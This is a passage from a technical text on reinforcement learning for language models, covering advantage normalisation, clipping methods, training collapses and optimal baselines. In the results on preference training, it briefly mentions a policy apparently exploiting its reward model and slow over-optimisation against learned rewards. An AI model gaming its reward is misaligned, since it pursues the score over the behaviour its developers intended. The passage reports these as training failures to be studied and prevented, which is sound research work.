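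Batch statistics are useful only if the batch is large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that normalising each small minibatch separately gives noisy means and standard deviations. Hu and colleagues suggest that with 1,024 or more responses, both are nearly constant, and dividing by a constant only rescales the gradient.

But a precise batch mean can still be a poor baseline. With one response per prompt, the mean comes almost entirely from other prompts, and a larger batch does not make it more specific to the prompt. REINFORCE++ shares this weakness with REINFORCE using a moving-average baseline.

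To test the method on preferences, Hu and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already undergone supervised training. They trained it on 20,000 prompts, using a reward model trained on about 700,000 human preference pairs. The table shows the results on Chat-Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Score | Length (tokens) | Score per token |
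|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 | 0.0544 |
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 | 0.0561 |
| ReMax | 1, plus a greedy one | 45.1 | 805 | 0.0560 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 | 0.0515 |

GRPO and REINFORCE++ tied on score, but REINFORCE++'s responses were 3% shorter and it drifted much less from the reference model during training. GRPO's reward rose quickly, but so did its KL divergence from the reference model, while REINFORCE++ improved more steadily. Hu and colleagues interpret GRPO's drift as a sign that it was exploiting the reward model. They may be right, and longer training might have made the exploitation visible, but the benchmark does not show that GRPO's responses were any worse. The shorter responses are also weak evidence for REINFORCE++, because ReMax's were shorter still and got practically the same score per token.

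The test also cannot isolate the effect of normalisation. The two methods used different numbers of responses per prompt, and GRPO normally applies the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. RLOO never divides by the group's spread, yet it scored 2.2 points below GRPO. If an unreliable spread were GRPO's main problem, one would expect RLOO to score higher than GRPO.

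The more convincing argument for REINFORCE++ is that it matched GRPO with a quarter as many responses, assuming all the methods made the same number of passes over the prompts.

### Maths experiments and their limits

The larger comparisons of normalisation use verifiable rewards. In the biggest, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and fitted a curve to its success rate as computation increased. The curve separates how fast a method learns from the level it would eventually reach. All three options they compared subtracted the group's mean. One then divided by the group's spread, one divided by the batch's spread, and one did not divide.

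The three options performed similarly. Khatri and colleagues chose the batch's spread for their final recipe, ScaleRL, because it was marginally better and had a sounder theoretical basis. When they then changed one part of the recipe at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run, most variants reached about the same final level but differed somewhat in efficiency. Hu and colleagues cite this study as confirmation that batch normalisation is better, which overstates the small difference it found.

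*Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes a similar comparison that found no significant difference in test performance or in how quickly responses grew longer. The model's developers still chose to normalise over minibatches, to avoid giving extra weight to very easy and very hard questions.

The narrow range of spreads possible with 0-or-1 rewards explains much of these results. With eight responses, the smallest spread a mixed group can have is 0.33, when one response differs from the other seven, and the largest is 0.5. Dividing by the group's spread can therefore change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.5. With 16 responses, the number in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the factor is about 2. With scores from a learned reward model, the factor has no such limit. In the example with rewards of 5.00 to 5.03, dividing by the group's spread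 multiplies the near-tie's relative weight by 200. A null result on maths problems is therefore weak evidence about whether the division is safe with preference rewards.

The spread of rewards across a batch can also become too small. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on maths problems of different difficulty, using eight responses per problem. On easy problems, the policy soon got nearly everything right and the spread of rewards fell sharply. Removing the division by the standard deviation made training on these problems more stable and effective, but made little difference on hard problems, where rewards stayed varied. Liu and colleagues explain the danger in terms of groups, but this experiment removed the division from batch normalisation. If 99% of a batch is correct, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and dividing by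 it produces advantages five times as large as when half the batch is correct. Kutalev and Markoff met the same problem with preference rewards late in training.

In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues subtracted the group's mean and varied only the divisor. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation gave clearly better accuracy than dividing by the group's. They suggest that it prevents excessive updates by making gradients smaller, which is plausible because the batch's standard deviation includes differences between prompts and is usually larger. But the cause remains uncertain, because optimisers such as AdamW largely undo a uniform change in gradient size, and this change is fairly uniform when the standard deviations of groups of eight responses differ by a factor of only 1.5.

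LitePPO, a method from Liu and colleagues, normalises by the spread of rewards across the batch and uses a loss that weights every token equally. GRPO averages the loss within each response first, so each token in a long response has less influence. LitePPO outperformed both GRPO and the more elaborate DAPO on models that had not been instruction-tuned. Because LitePPO changes both the loss and the normalisation, we can't tell from its success how much normalising by the batch's spread contributed.

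Hu and colleagues' own maths experiments support batch normalisation more strongly. In the most striking one, they trained on just 30 competition problems. GRPO reached 95% on those problems but solved none of the next year's at the first attempt, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% and solved 2.5% of the next year's. A training set this small is easy to memorise, and REINFORCE++ had fitted it less closely, so the test does not show which method would generalise better at equal training accuracy. In a more realistic test, in which models solved problems using Python, the version of REINFORCE++ that also subtracts the group's mean averaged 24.1% across five benchmarks, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. That version also used a different KL estimate from GRPO's.

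### Outliers in reward-model scores

A reward model can give a response an extreme score, by mistake or because the response is unusually good. GRPO limits the direct effect of this outlier because no normalised advantage in a group of $k$ responses can exceed $\sqrt{k-1}$, which is 1.73 for four responses and 2.65 for eight. However, the outlier also shrinks the differences between the other responses' advantages. Suppose four responses score 4, 5, 6 and 50. Their advantages are −0.63, −0.58, −0.53 and 1.73, so the policy learns almost nothing about which of the first three is best.

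An outlier affects more responses under batch normalisation than under normalisation within a prompt. Suppose 1,023 scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one more response scores 100. The batch's standard deviation rises to about 3.3. The outlier gets an advantage of about 30, while the other responses' advantages shrink to less than a third of their normal size. Hu and colleagues describe batch normalisation as robust to outliers, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Their program also clips rewards, which would protect against such cases.

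Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, trace the problem to how developers train reward models. Under the Bradley–Terry model, widening the gap between a preferred and a rejected response always makes the recorded choice more probable. Training can therefore keep pushing scores apart, and nothing fixes their range. Niu and colleagues replace the scores with ranks within the group. If the best of $k$ responses has rank 1, a response with rank $q$ gets the reward

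$$\tilde r = \frac{k-q}{k-1}.$$

Ranking turns the scores 4, 5, 6 and 50 into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. After GRPO's normalisation, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the outlier no longer hides the order of the other three. But the scores 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03 get these same ranks and advantages, so ranking does not fix the near-tie problem.

Ranking also makes the training curve useless as a measure of progress, because without ties the average rank reward in every group is one half, however good the responses are. Gao and colleagues' analysis of within-group win rates shows that the policy still receives a useful gradient, which favours responses that tend to beat its other responses.

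Niu and colleagues tested ranks on open-ended writing with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which scored 70.9 on the benchmark WritingBench after supervised training. Training it with GRPO and an existing reward model raised this to 72.9 with raw scores and 73.6 with ranks. With a second reward model, the figures were 73.1 and 74.7. The gains from using ranks are modest, perhaps because GRPO already removes most of the effect of a changing score range. Training with a new reward model that ranks several responses together raised the score to 81.3. Because this is a different reward model with different training data, the much larger improvement is better evidence about the quality of the judgements than about normalisation.

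### GRPO on a noisy preference reward

Social bias is a harder case for a reward model because people disagree about which responses are biased. *BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, to give less biased responses. The reward model had 0.1 billion parameters and learned from other language models' bias ratings. The study compared GRPO, with four responses per prompt, against PPO and a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Lower is better for the two toxicity measures, and higher is better for the two accuracy measures.

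| Measure | Before training | DPO variant | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, BOLD prompts | 0.0293 | 0.0222 | 0.0268 | 0.0140 |
| Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.0282 | 0.0234 | 0.0262 | 0.0198 |
| Avoiding stereotypes, BBQ questions | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Truthfulness, TruthfulQA questions | 38.4% | 39.4% | 39.3% | 39.4% |

GRPO did best or tied for best on every measure. The result was similar with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, except that all three methods lowered its BBQ score.

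Reddy and colleagues attribute the improvement to stability. The loss of PPO's value network fell only from 0.251 to 0.213 during training, and PPO's reward curve was jagged. The standard deviation of rewards averaged 0.143 under PPO and 0.067 under GRPO, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the spread of rewards is not the variance of the gradient. A policy that answers more uniformly has a smaller spread of rewards, and GRPO scales the advantages back up when it divides by that spread. The experiment supports comparing several responses instead of relying on a poor value network, but it did not test whether dividing by the group's spread helped.

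Group size made a large difference. As it increased from two to four to eight responses per prompt, the BBQ score rose from 27.8% to 31.2% and then 37.8%, and toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.0242 to 0.0198 and then 0.0115. With two responses, the normalised advantages are always −1 and 1 whenever the rewards differ, so they lose all information about the size of the difference. Larger groups preserve more of the relative differences, give a less noisy mean and supply more responses to learn from. Reddy and colleagues did not hold the total number of responses fixed, so their results do not separate the effect of having more responses from the other two.

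## Ratio and gradient-norm clipping: runs that collapsed with and without them

Normalising the advantages controls only one factor in a token's gradient. The probability ratio and the log-probability gradient can still be very large, so a few extreme tokens can dominate an update. Most training programs use ratio clipping and gradient-norm clipping to limit this. Some runs have collapsed with both in use, and others have improved without ratio clipping.

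### How norm clipping can reverse a gradient

Gradient-norm clipping replaces the batch gradient $\hat g$ with

$$\mathrm{clip}_c(\hat g) = \hat g\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\|\hat g\|}\right),$$

where the threshold $c$ is often 1. Each update keeps its direction, but the average update may not, because clipping shortens large gradients and leaves small ones alone.

Suppose a model has one parameter, and the batch gradient is +9 with probability 0.1 and −0.5 with probability 0.9.

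| | Rare batch (10%) | Common batch (90%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped | +9 | −0.5 | +0.45 | 2.85 |
| Clipped at 1 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.35 | 0.45 |

Clipping makes the gradient more than six times steadier but gives its average the wrong sign, so training would move steadily away from the better policy. In preference training, the gradient could be skewed like this if the policy rarely produces a response that scores far above the rest.

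The reversal happens only if the noise is skewed. With symmetric noise, for every gradient that overshoots the true one, another that undershoots it by the same amount is equally likely. Clipping can shrink the average of the two, but it cannot make that average point against the true gradient.

Larger batches also help because the program averages the gradients before clipping. The average of 100 independent gradients from the example exceeds 1 only about 4% of the time, so clipping at 1 would barely change the result.

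### Heavy tails in PPO gradients

The case for clipping is strongest when gradients are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. For a heavy-tailed quantity $w$, the probability of exceeding a large value $t$ falls only as a power of $t$:

$$P(w\ge t)\sim t^{-\alpha}.$$

If the tail index $\alpha$ is below 2, the variance is infinite, and a larger batch reduces the noise much more slowly than usual. Clipping guarantees a finite variance, since no update can be longer than $c$, and this may justify accepting some bias.

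Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, looked for heavy tails in the gradients from eight simulated control tasks. They held the policy fixed at various points in training, collected gradients, and measured how large the biggest ones were compared with the rest. The tails grew heavier as training went on.

In the first update on each batch, the advantages caused the heavy tails in the gradients. The tails disappeared once Garg and colleagues divided the gradients by their advantages. The outliers were mostly negative advantages, which the researchers traced to a value network that overestimated the value of poor actions.

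Later updates on the same batch added a second cause, the probability ratios. In these tasks, the policy draws each action from a normal distribution. If the current policy has standard deviation $\sigma_1$ and the older policy that generated the data has a smaller one, $\sigma_2$, the ratio has tail index

$$\alpha=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2}.$$

If the new standard deviation is 1.5 times the old one, the index is 1.8 and the ratio has infinite variance, even though its average is 1.

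A language model chooses from a finite vocabulary, so a token's ratio can be no larger than one divided by its old probability. But if that probability was one in a million, the ratio can be as high as a million, which is large enough to ruin an update.

To test whether clipping works mainly by suppressing outliers, Garg and colleagues replaced PPO's ratio clipping, value-loss clipping and gradient-norm clipping with a geometric median of means. This method splits the batch into groups, averages the gradients in each, and picks the point with the smallest total distance to those averages, so a few extreme groups have little influence. PPO with this method nearly matched standard PPO and needed less tuning. At the small learning rate used in these experiments, PPO without any clipping stayed about as close to the old policy as standard PPO did, so clipping's main contribution there cannot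 be keeping the policy close.

However, a robust estimator can have the same bias as clipping. In the example with +9 and −0.5, the median of single gradients is −0.5, which also has the wrong sign.

### The case that ratio clipping leaves open

For a token with a negative advantage, PPO's objective is flat only when the ratio $\rho$ is below $1-\varepsilon$. If the ratio is large, the minimum is the unclipped term, $\rho A$, so the loss $\rho|A|$ grows without limit as the ratio increases.

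This lets the gradient lower a bad token's probability if it has risen, but nothing limits how strongly it does so. The table shows the weight on a token's log-probability gradient for $\varepsilon=0.2$. The last column adds a second limit, explained below.

| Ratio | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 | Advantage −1, with a second clip at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
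| 148 | 0 | −148 | 0 |

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) ran into this case while studying very small adapters, which are sets of trainable numbers added to a frozen model. Theirs had 1 to 256 trainable numbers, each affecting every layer. They trained the adapters with GRPO on maths problems with verifiable rewards, and clipped ratios at 0.2 and gradient norms at 1.

The program took one step on each batch, so every ratio should have been exactly 1. But it calculated the old probabilities in a separate pass with 16-bit numbers, and the resulting errors could reach several nats (units of natural logarithm) for unlikely tokens. An error of 5 nats turns a ratio of 1 into 148.

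In a few runs, the gradient norm before clipping jumped to between 100 and $10^{11}$. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with 64 trainable parameters, the training reward fell from 0.59 to 0.01 and never recovered. In another, a maths-specialised model's accuracy on school maths problems dropped from 82% to 40%. This never happened with instruction-tuned models or with ordinary adapters, which have many more parameters.

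Gradient-norm clipping did not prevent the collapse because it limits the size of an update without changing its direction. If one token contributes a gradient of norm 100,000 and the rest of the batch contributes 1, the clipped gradient still comes almost entirely from that token. With such a small adapter, a step in a bad direction changes the whole network at once. The damaged models wrote responses that ran past the length limit, so every response in a group scored zero and GRPO had no reward differences to learn from.

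Kulkarni and colleagues fixed the problem with dual clipping, a method from 2020 that adds a second limit for tokens with negative advantages:

$$\max\Big(\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A\big),\ \delta A\Big), \qquad A<0,\ \delta=2.$$

Once the ratio exceeds 2, the objective is flat, so the token contributes no gradient. With this change, gradient norms in the affected runs stayed below 5.

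Dual clipping also ignores a bad token whose probability really has more than doubled, which is the case that most needs correcting. This should be rare when the program uses each batch once, but becomes more likely as it reuses older responses.

The gap does not depend on the type of reward. PPO with a learned preference reward also has negative advantages and ratios calculated from rounded numbers, so it could fail in the same way. A larger adapter or full fine-tuning may make this failure less likely, since the ordinary adapters in this study were unaffected.

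### Training without ratio clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, switched off ratio clipping. One model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the gradients exploded and accuracy fell sharply. The same model also improved with clipping on.

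The reward in this run was a coin flip, so the rise in accuracy cannot have come from information in the reward. Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do less damage to a model that already gets most answers right, so such a model is more likely to improve. Other researchers attribute such gains to memorised test questions or flaws in the evaluation.

The coin-flip reward is a useful stress test for clipping because it is unrelated to the response, so the true policy gradient is zero and the updates are essentially noise. The explosion shows that noise alone can destabilise an unclipped run, but it doesn't show how soon this would happen with a real reward.

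A 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model behaved differently under the same random rewards, often improving without clipping, while some clipped runs got worse. Clipping had affected at most 0.2% of its tokens, so there was little clipping to remove. Chen and colleagues also tried tighter thresholds of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs each. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones ended at about 70% accuracy whatever the threshold. The researchers attribute the Qwen model's stability partly to its response limit of about 4,000 tokens, half the Llama model's.

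Removing clipping also made the Qwen model's choices more varied, with entropy rising during unclipped training and falling during clipped training. The rise seems to contradict the earlier finding by Huang, Yan and colleagues that noisy updates reduce variety. But their proof assumed that entropy is concave along every update, which can fail because training directly changes logits, not probabilities.

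Suppose a policy chooses between two options and one has probability 0.9. Moving that option's logit up or down by 0.5, with equal chance, raises the average entropy from 0.325 to 0.333. Small random shifts raise average entropy whenever one option has a probability above about 0.82. When Chen and colleagues sampled responses to 500 training questions, 358 of the questions had response distributions skewed enough for noise to increase entropy.

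They propose no new safeguard. They say ratio clipping keeps updates small but provides no learning signal, and they cite the exploding run as evidence that some models need clipping.

### Masking tokens by their predicted effect

Ratio clipping has almost no effect when a run takes only one step per batch. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025) showed in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* that such runs can still collapse. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with verifiable rewards and deliberately aggressive settings, using five times the standard learning rate and 96 responses per batch instead of 1,152. REINFORCE, GRPO and a GRPO variant that does not divide by the group's spread all learned quickly at first, then fell below the untrained model's accuracy.

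Melo and colleagues next updated the policy two or five times on each batch, so that clipping could take effect, and varied the clipping threshold. The usual value of 0.2 did not prevent collapse. Tighter limits made training steadier but lowered accuracy, and accuracy fell more with five updates than with two. A strong KL penalty had a similar trade-off.

Their own method, Curvature-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), predicts the effect of each token before the update takes place. It treats the final layer of the network as a small model of the whole. For each token, it works out the step that the optimiser would take for that token alone, $\Delta\psi$, and estimates how far this step would move the policy:

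$$m_F = \tfrac12\,\Delta\psi^\top \tilde F\,\Delta\psi.$$

The Fisher information matrix $\tilde F$ measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in the final layer's parameters. CAPO uses it to approximate the KL divergence between the policies before and after the step. CAPO also estimates how much the step would change the expected reward. If either estimate is outside its limits, CAPO leaves the token out of the gradient.

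CAPO rejected at most about 8% of tokens early in training and less than 2% later, and it increased the time per step by less than 3%. In results averaged over five seeds, its training stayed stable long after the other aggressive runs had collapsed. Adding the same filter to the other two methods also prevented their collapse.

On the MATH problems, CAPO needed a thirtieth as many responses as GRPO with standard settings. Much of that reduction comes from the higher learning rate and smaller batch, since the unfiltered methods also learned faster under those settings before they failed. CAPO allowed training to continue under them.

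The filter adds its own bias, because whether it keeps a token depends on which token the policy sampled. It also predicts policy shifts imperfectly, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 between the estimated and measured shifts for whole batches, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. The limits needed manual tuning and differed by factors of 10 or more between methods, so an engineer could not simply copy them to a preference task.

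### When harder clipping removes useful tokens

CAPO and ratio clipping both try to stop updates that move the policy too far. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, argue that how far an update moves the policy does not reliably predict whether it does harm. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with separate upper and lower clipping limits, to train the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 to answer questions by searching tables and text. The verifiable reward was based on word overlap with the correct answer. Clipping more of the tokens with negative advantages led to collapse in SmolLM3 and did not reliably stabilise two other models.

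Their explanation starts from what a small update does to the tokens that the policy did not choose. If the sampled token $s$ has probability $p_s$ and advantage $A$, the probability of another token $i$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta p_i = \eta A\,p_i\,(C-p_s-p_i), \qquad C=\sum_j p_j^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Take four tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so that $C=0.42$. If the policy samples one of the last two and gets a negative advantage, the update makes that token less likely. It also makes the 0.6 token more likely, while the two remaining tokens lose a little probability. The distribution becomes more concentrated.

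If the policy instead samples the 0.6 token and gets a negative advantage, probability moves to the alternatives and entropy rises. A positive advantage has the reverse effect, spreading the distribution out when the sampled token is unlikely and sharpening it when the token is likely.

Ratio clipping affects unlikely tokens most, because their ratios vary most. Tightening the ratio limit for negative advantages therefore mainly removes updates that make unlikely tokens even less likely, which reduce entropy. Updates that make likely tokens less likely remain, so entropy can rise until the model produces unrelated text.

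To test this account, YSS and colleagues trained SmolLM3 on maths problems using one group of tokens at a time:

| Tokens used | Change in entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, positive advantage | Fell | Stable, but soon stopped improving |
| Unlikely, positive advantage | Rose | Collapsed |
| Likely, negative advantage | Rose | Collapsed |
| Unlikely, negative advantage | Fell | Often improved early, then collapsed into repetitive text |

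Using both groups with positive advantages was stable and performed about as well as DAPO. Using both groups with negative advantages led to fast learning, then collapse.

Their remedy, Winner Advantage Policy Optimization (WAPO), trains only on responses that score above their group's average. It replaces each advantage with $A^+=\max(A,0)$ and keeps the upper clipping limit. This also closes the gap in PPO's objective, because no token has a negative advantage.

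When rewards are 0 or 1, dropping the incorrect responses does not change the direction of a prompt's average gradient. If the policy succeeds with probability $q$ and the advantage is the reward minus $q$, correct responses contribute $(1-q)\nabla_\theta q$ on average and incorrect ones contribute $q\nabla_\theta q$. WAPO keeps only the contribution from correct responses, and its factor of $1-q$ gives more weight to hard prompts.

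The table shows accuracy for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at its best checkpoint. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips one ratio for the whole response instead of one for each token. The first two tasks are question answering with search, and the other two are maths. All four use verifiable rewards.

| Task | DAPO | GRPO | GSPO | WAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTT-QA | Collapsed within 100 steps | 20.7% | 27.6% | 37.4% |
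| HotpotQA | 16.6%, then collapsed | 30.7% | 41.3% | 45.8% |
| MATH-500 | 78.0% | 79.5% | 78.6% | 78.9% |
| NuminaMath-LEAN | 63.0% | 64.8% | 65.2% | 62.0% |

Across three models and four tasks, DAPO collapsed in six of the 12 settings, GRPO in one, and GSPO and WAPO in none. WAPO performed best on the search tasks, where other methods were least stable, but had no advantage on maths. It also performed worse than DAPO and GRPO when SmolLM3 was trained on OTT-QA.

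GSPO clips ratios at the usual threshold of 0.2, but its ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so an error of 5 nats in one token of a 1,000-token response changes it by only 0.5%. GSPO's record therefore makes the experiments stronger evidence against clipping tokens separately than against clipping in general. GRPO, which clips tokens separately, worked best with $\varepsilon=9$. At that setting, the lower limit is negative and never applies, and the upper limit allows a tenfold rise in probability.

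WAPO is riskier with a learned preference reward. If the group's average score is 5, a response that scores 4 and one that scores −20 both get an advantage of zero. A policy being trained to be harmless would therefore learn what its better responses have in common, but not directly which of its worse ones are dangerous.

### Separate limits for parts of the network

Ordinary gradient-norm clipping uses one norm for the whole network, so a large gradient in one part shrinks the updates everywhere. If the gradient has norm 10 in one group of parameters and 0.5 in another, clipping the whole gradient to norm 1 reduces these to about 1 and 0.05, even though the second group's norm was already below 1.

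Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *AGGC*, propose adaptive group-wise gradient clipping, which gives each type of module its own limits. All the query projections in a transformer form one group, for instance, and all the value projections another. For group $j$ with current gradient norm $n_j$, the method keeps a moving average,

$$S_j \leftarrow \beta S_j + (1-\beta)\,n_j,$$

and allows norms between $\alpha_{\text{low}}S_j$ and $\alpha_{\text{high}}S_j$, with a fixed minimum for the lower limit. It shrinks gradients that are too long and enlarges those that are too short. The permitted range starts wide and narrows during training.

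Because each group gets its own scaling factor, the method can change the direction of the overall gradient, which ordinary norm clipping never does within a single update. Enlarging short gradients is also risky, because if a gradient is small because little is left to learn, scaling it up mostly amplifies noise. Advantage whitening had a similar effect late in training for Kutalev and Markoff.

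The moving average also gives weak protection against a numerical explosion, because it includes the current norm. With $\beta=0.99$ and $\alpha_{\text{high}}=2$, the upper limit is always at least 2% of the current norm, so a spike of $10^{11}$ would still leave a gradient norm of at least $2\times10^9$. These rules suit moderate differences between modules, but failures like those of the small adapters would still require a fixed limit.

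Most of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, where the training text is fixed and there are no rewards or ratios. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 72.9% on school maths problems with AGGC and 69.5% with the same kind of adapter but no AGGC. A Llama 2 model improved on maths and code, but its score in a conversation test fell from 4.59 to 2.95, which Li and colleagues attribute to the model failing to stop writing. They report that AGGC also stabilised GRPO with verifiable rewards.

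### Clipping when the reward is learned

Clipping appeared far less important in the earlier tests on preference rewards. Gradient-norm thresholds hardly mattered in the PPO-max ablations, and ratio clipping was rarely active in the Cohere experiments. Those runs produced ordinary chat replies or short summaries, whereas most of the collapses above involved long reasoning, repeated searches or unusually aggressive settings. A longer response is more likely to contain an extreme token, so the two sets of results can both be right.

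Learned rewards can produce extreme advantages, a danger that right-or-wrong rewards largely avoid. Under batch normalisation, as in the earlier outlier example, one badly misjudged response can get an advantage of about −30. Dual clipping at 2 would still allow each of its tokens a weight of up to −60, because it limits only the ratio. Clipping the reward or the advantage addresses that part of the problem.

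Ratio clipping also does little to stop slow over-optimisation. Its limits are set relative to the policy that generated the latest batch, so they move with each batch. If a token's probability rises by 20% with each batch, it is about six times as high after ten batches, without the ratio passing 1.2. The KL penalty reflects this drift because its reference model stays fixed.

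## Choosing the baseline that minimises variance: the Optimal Token Baseline and its rivals

Clipping limits the damage from extreme gradients, but a better baseline can make them rarer without adding bias. Most baselines, including PPO's value network and RLOO's leave-one-out mean, estimate the policy's expected reward for the prompt. Expected reward minimises variance only in special cases, although it is often described as the variance-minimising baseline, including by Xu and Ding (2025) in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) had already noted in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that the average reward is widely used even though it is not optimal.

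### The best constant baseline

Let $u$ stand for a response's log-probability gradient, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. With a constant baseline $b$, a single-response estimate is $(R-b)u$. Its variance is its expected squared length minus the squared length of the true gradient. The baseline doesn't affect the true gradient, so only the first part matters:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\|u\|^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R^2\|u\|^2\big] - 2b\,\mathbb{E}\big[R\|u\|^2\big] + b^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|u\|^2\big].$$

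Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives the minimum:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|u\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|u\|^2\big]} = \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,\|u\|^2)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|u\|^2\big]}.$$

The best baseline, $b^*$, is the average reward weighted by the squared length of each response's gradient $u$. It equals the expected reward only if reward and squared gradient length are uncorrelated, for example because all gradients have the same length. Any other baseline $b$ adds exactly $\mathbb{E}[\|u\|^2]\,(b-b^*)^2$ to the variance.

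Suppose a policy with one logit gives response A with probability 0.9 and response B with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The log-probability derivative is 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B, so the squared derivative is 81 times as large for B as for A. The true gradient of the expected reward is 0.09.

| Baseline | Estimate from A | Estimate from B | Variance | Variance with both rewards raised by 10 |
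|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0009 | 9.18 |
| Mean reward, 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.0576 | 0.0576 |
| Optimal, 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the mean reward makes the variance 64 times larger than it is with no baseline. The mean is close to A's reward, so B has a large advantage as well as a large gradient, and the estimate changes sharply in the rare batches that contain B. The optimal baseline is close to B's reward.

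This does not justify dropping the baseline in preference training, because having no baseline is by far the worst choice when the reward has an arbitrary offset of 10 (last column).

### From responses to tokens

Using the optimal baseline directly takes a lot of compute, because finding each response's gradient length normally requires a separate backward pass through the network. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) approximates this length with little compute and gives each token position its own baseline. A token's advantage is then the reward still to come minus the baseline for its position.

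The exact solution involves the inner product between the gradients of every pair of tokens. Each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so storing them all is impractical. Li and colleagues assume that the gradients within a response point in broadly similar directions, so they replace the inner products with the response's total squared gradient length. They then count only the tokens up to the current one, assuming that the later tokens contribute about the same amount for every response to a prompt.

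To estimate each token's squared gradient length, they use probabilities that the model has already computed:

$$\hat w_t = 1 - 2\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) + \sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2,$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. This is the exact squared length at the model's output scores. If a token has probability 0.9 and its only alternative has 0.1, choosing the first gives 0.02 and choosing the second gives 1.62. The ratio is 81, as in the example. Modern models normalise the input to their final layer, so that layer's gradient length is almost proportional to the length at the output scores. Extending this to the whole network requires the further assumption that the earlier layers pass gradients back evenly.

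The baseline for position $t$ in a group of $N$ responses is

$$\hat B_t = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^N G_t^{(i)}\,\hat W_t^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^N \hat W_t^{(i)}}, \qquad \hat W_t^{(i)} = \sum_{j=1}^t \hat w_j^{(i)},$$

where $G_t^{(i)}$ is response $i$'s reward from token $t$ onwards. Suppose three responses have final rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and their running totals $\hat W_t$ at an early token are 10, 10 and 30. The baseline is 0.4. If the totals later reach 40, 30 and 30, it rises to 0.7, and a correct response's advantage falls from 0.6 to 0.3. This change reflects how uncertain the policy was along each response. It doesn't identify the tokens that led to the correct answer.

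The derivation is weak because it relies on different tokens' gradients pointing in similar directions on average, whereas the earlier discussion of long responses showed that their inner products average zero. Li and colleagues found that weighting by the running total worked better than weighting by the current token alone, which supports the running total in practice but leaves its derivation in doubt.

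The group estimate also includes each response's own reward, which biases the gradient. With GRPO's plain mean, this only multiplies the average gradient by $(N-1)/N$. With the weighted mean, it most reduces the contributions of responses with the largest gradients. In the example with A and B, groups of four give an average gradient of 0.026 with the weighted mean and 0.0675 with the plain mean, while the true gradient is 0.09. The bias is probably smaller for long responses, because their running totals differ less, but it may not be negligible in small groups.

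### Stability with small groups

Li and colleagues tested the method on maths problems, using verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer directly and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve problems with Python over up to five turns. The table gives each method's peak accuracy during training. SimpleTIR is a method for tool use that filters out invalid attempts.

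| Method | AIME 2025, direct | MATH-500, direct | AIME 2025, Python | MATH-500, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.3% | 90.5% | 18.5% | 76.9% |
| RLOO | 24.4% | 90.6% | 20.1% | 76.1% |
| Optimal baseline, one per response | 30.1% | 90.8% | 21.2% | 75.7% |
| SimpleTIR | – | – | 26.7% | 82.3% |
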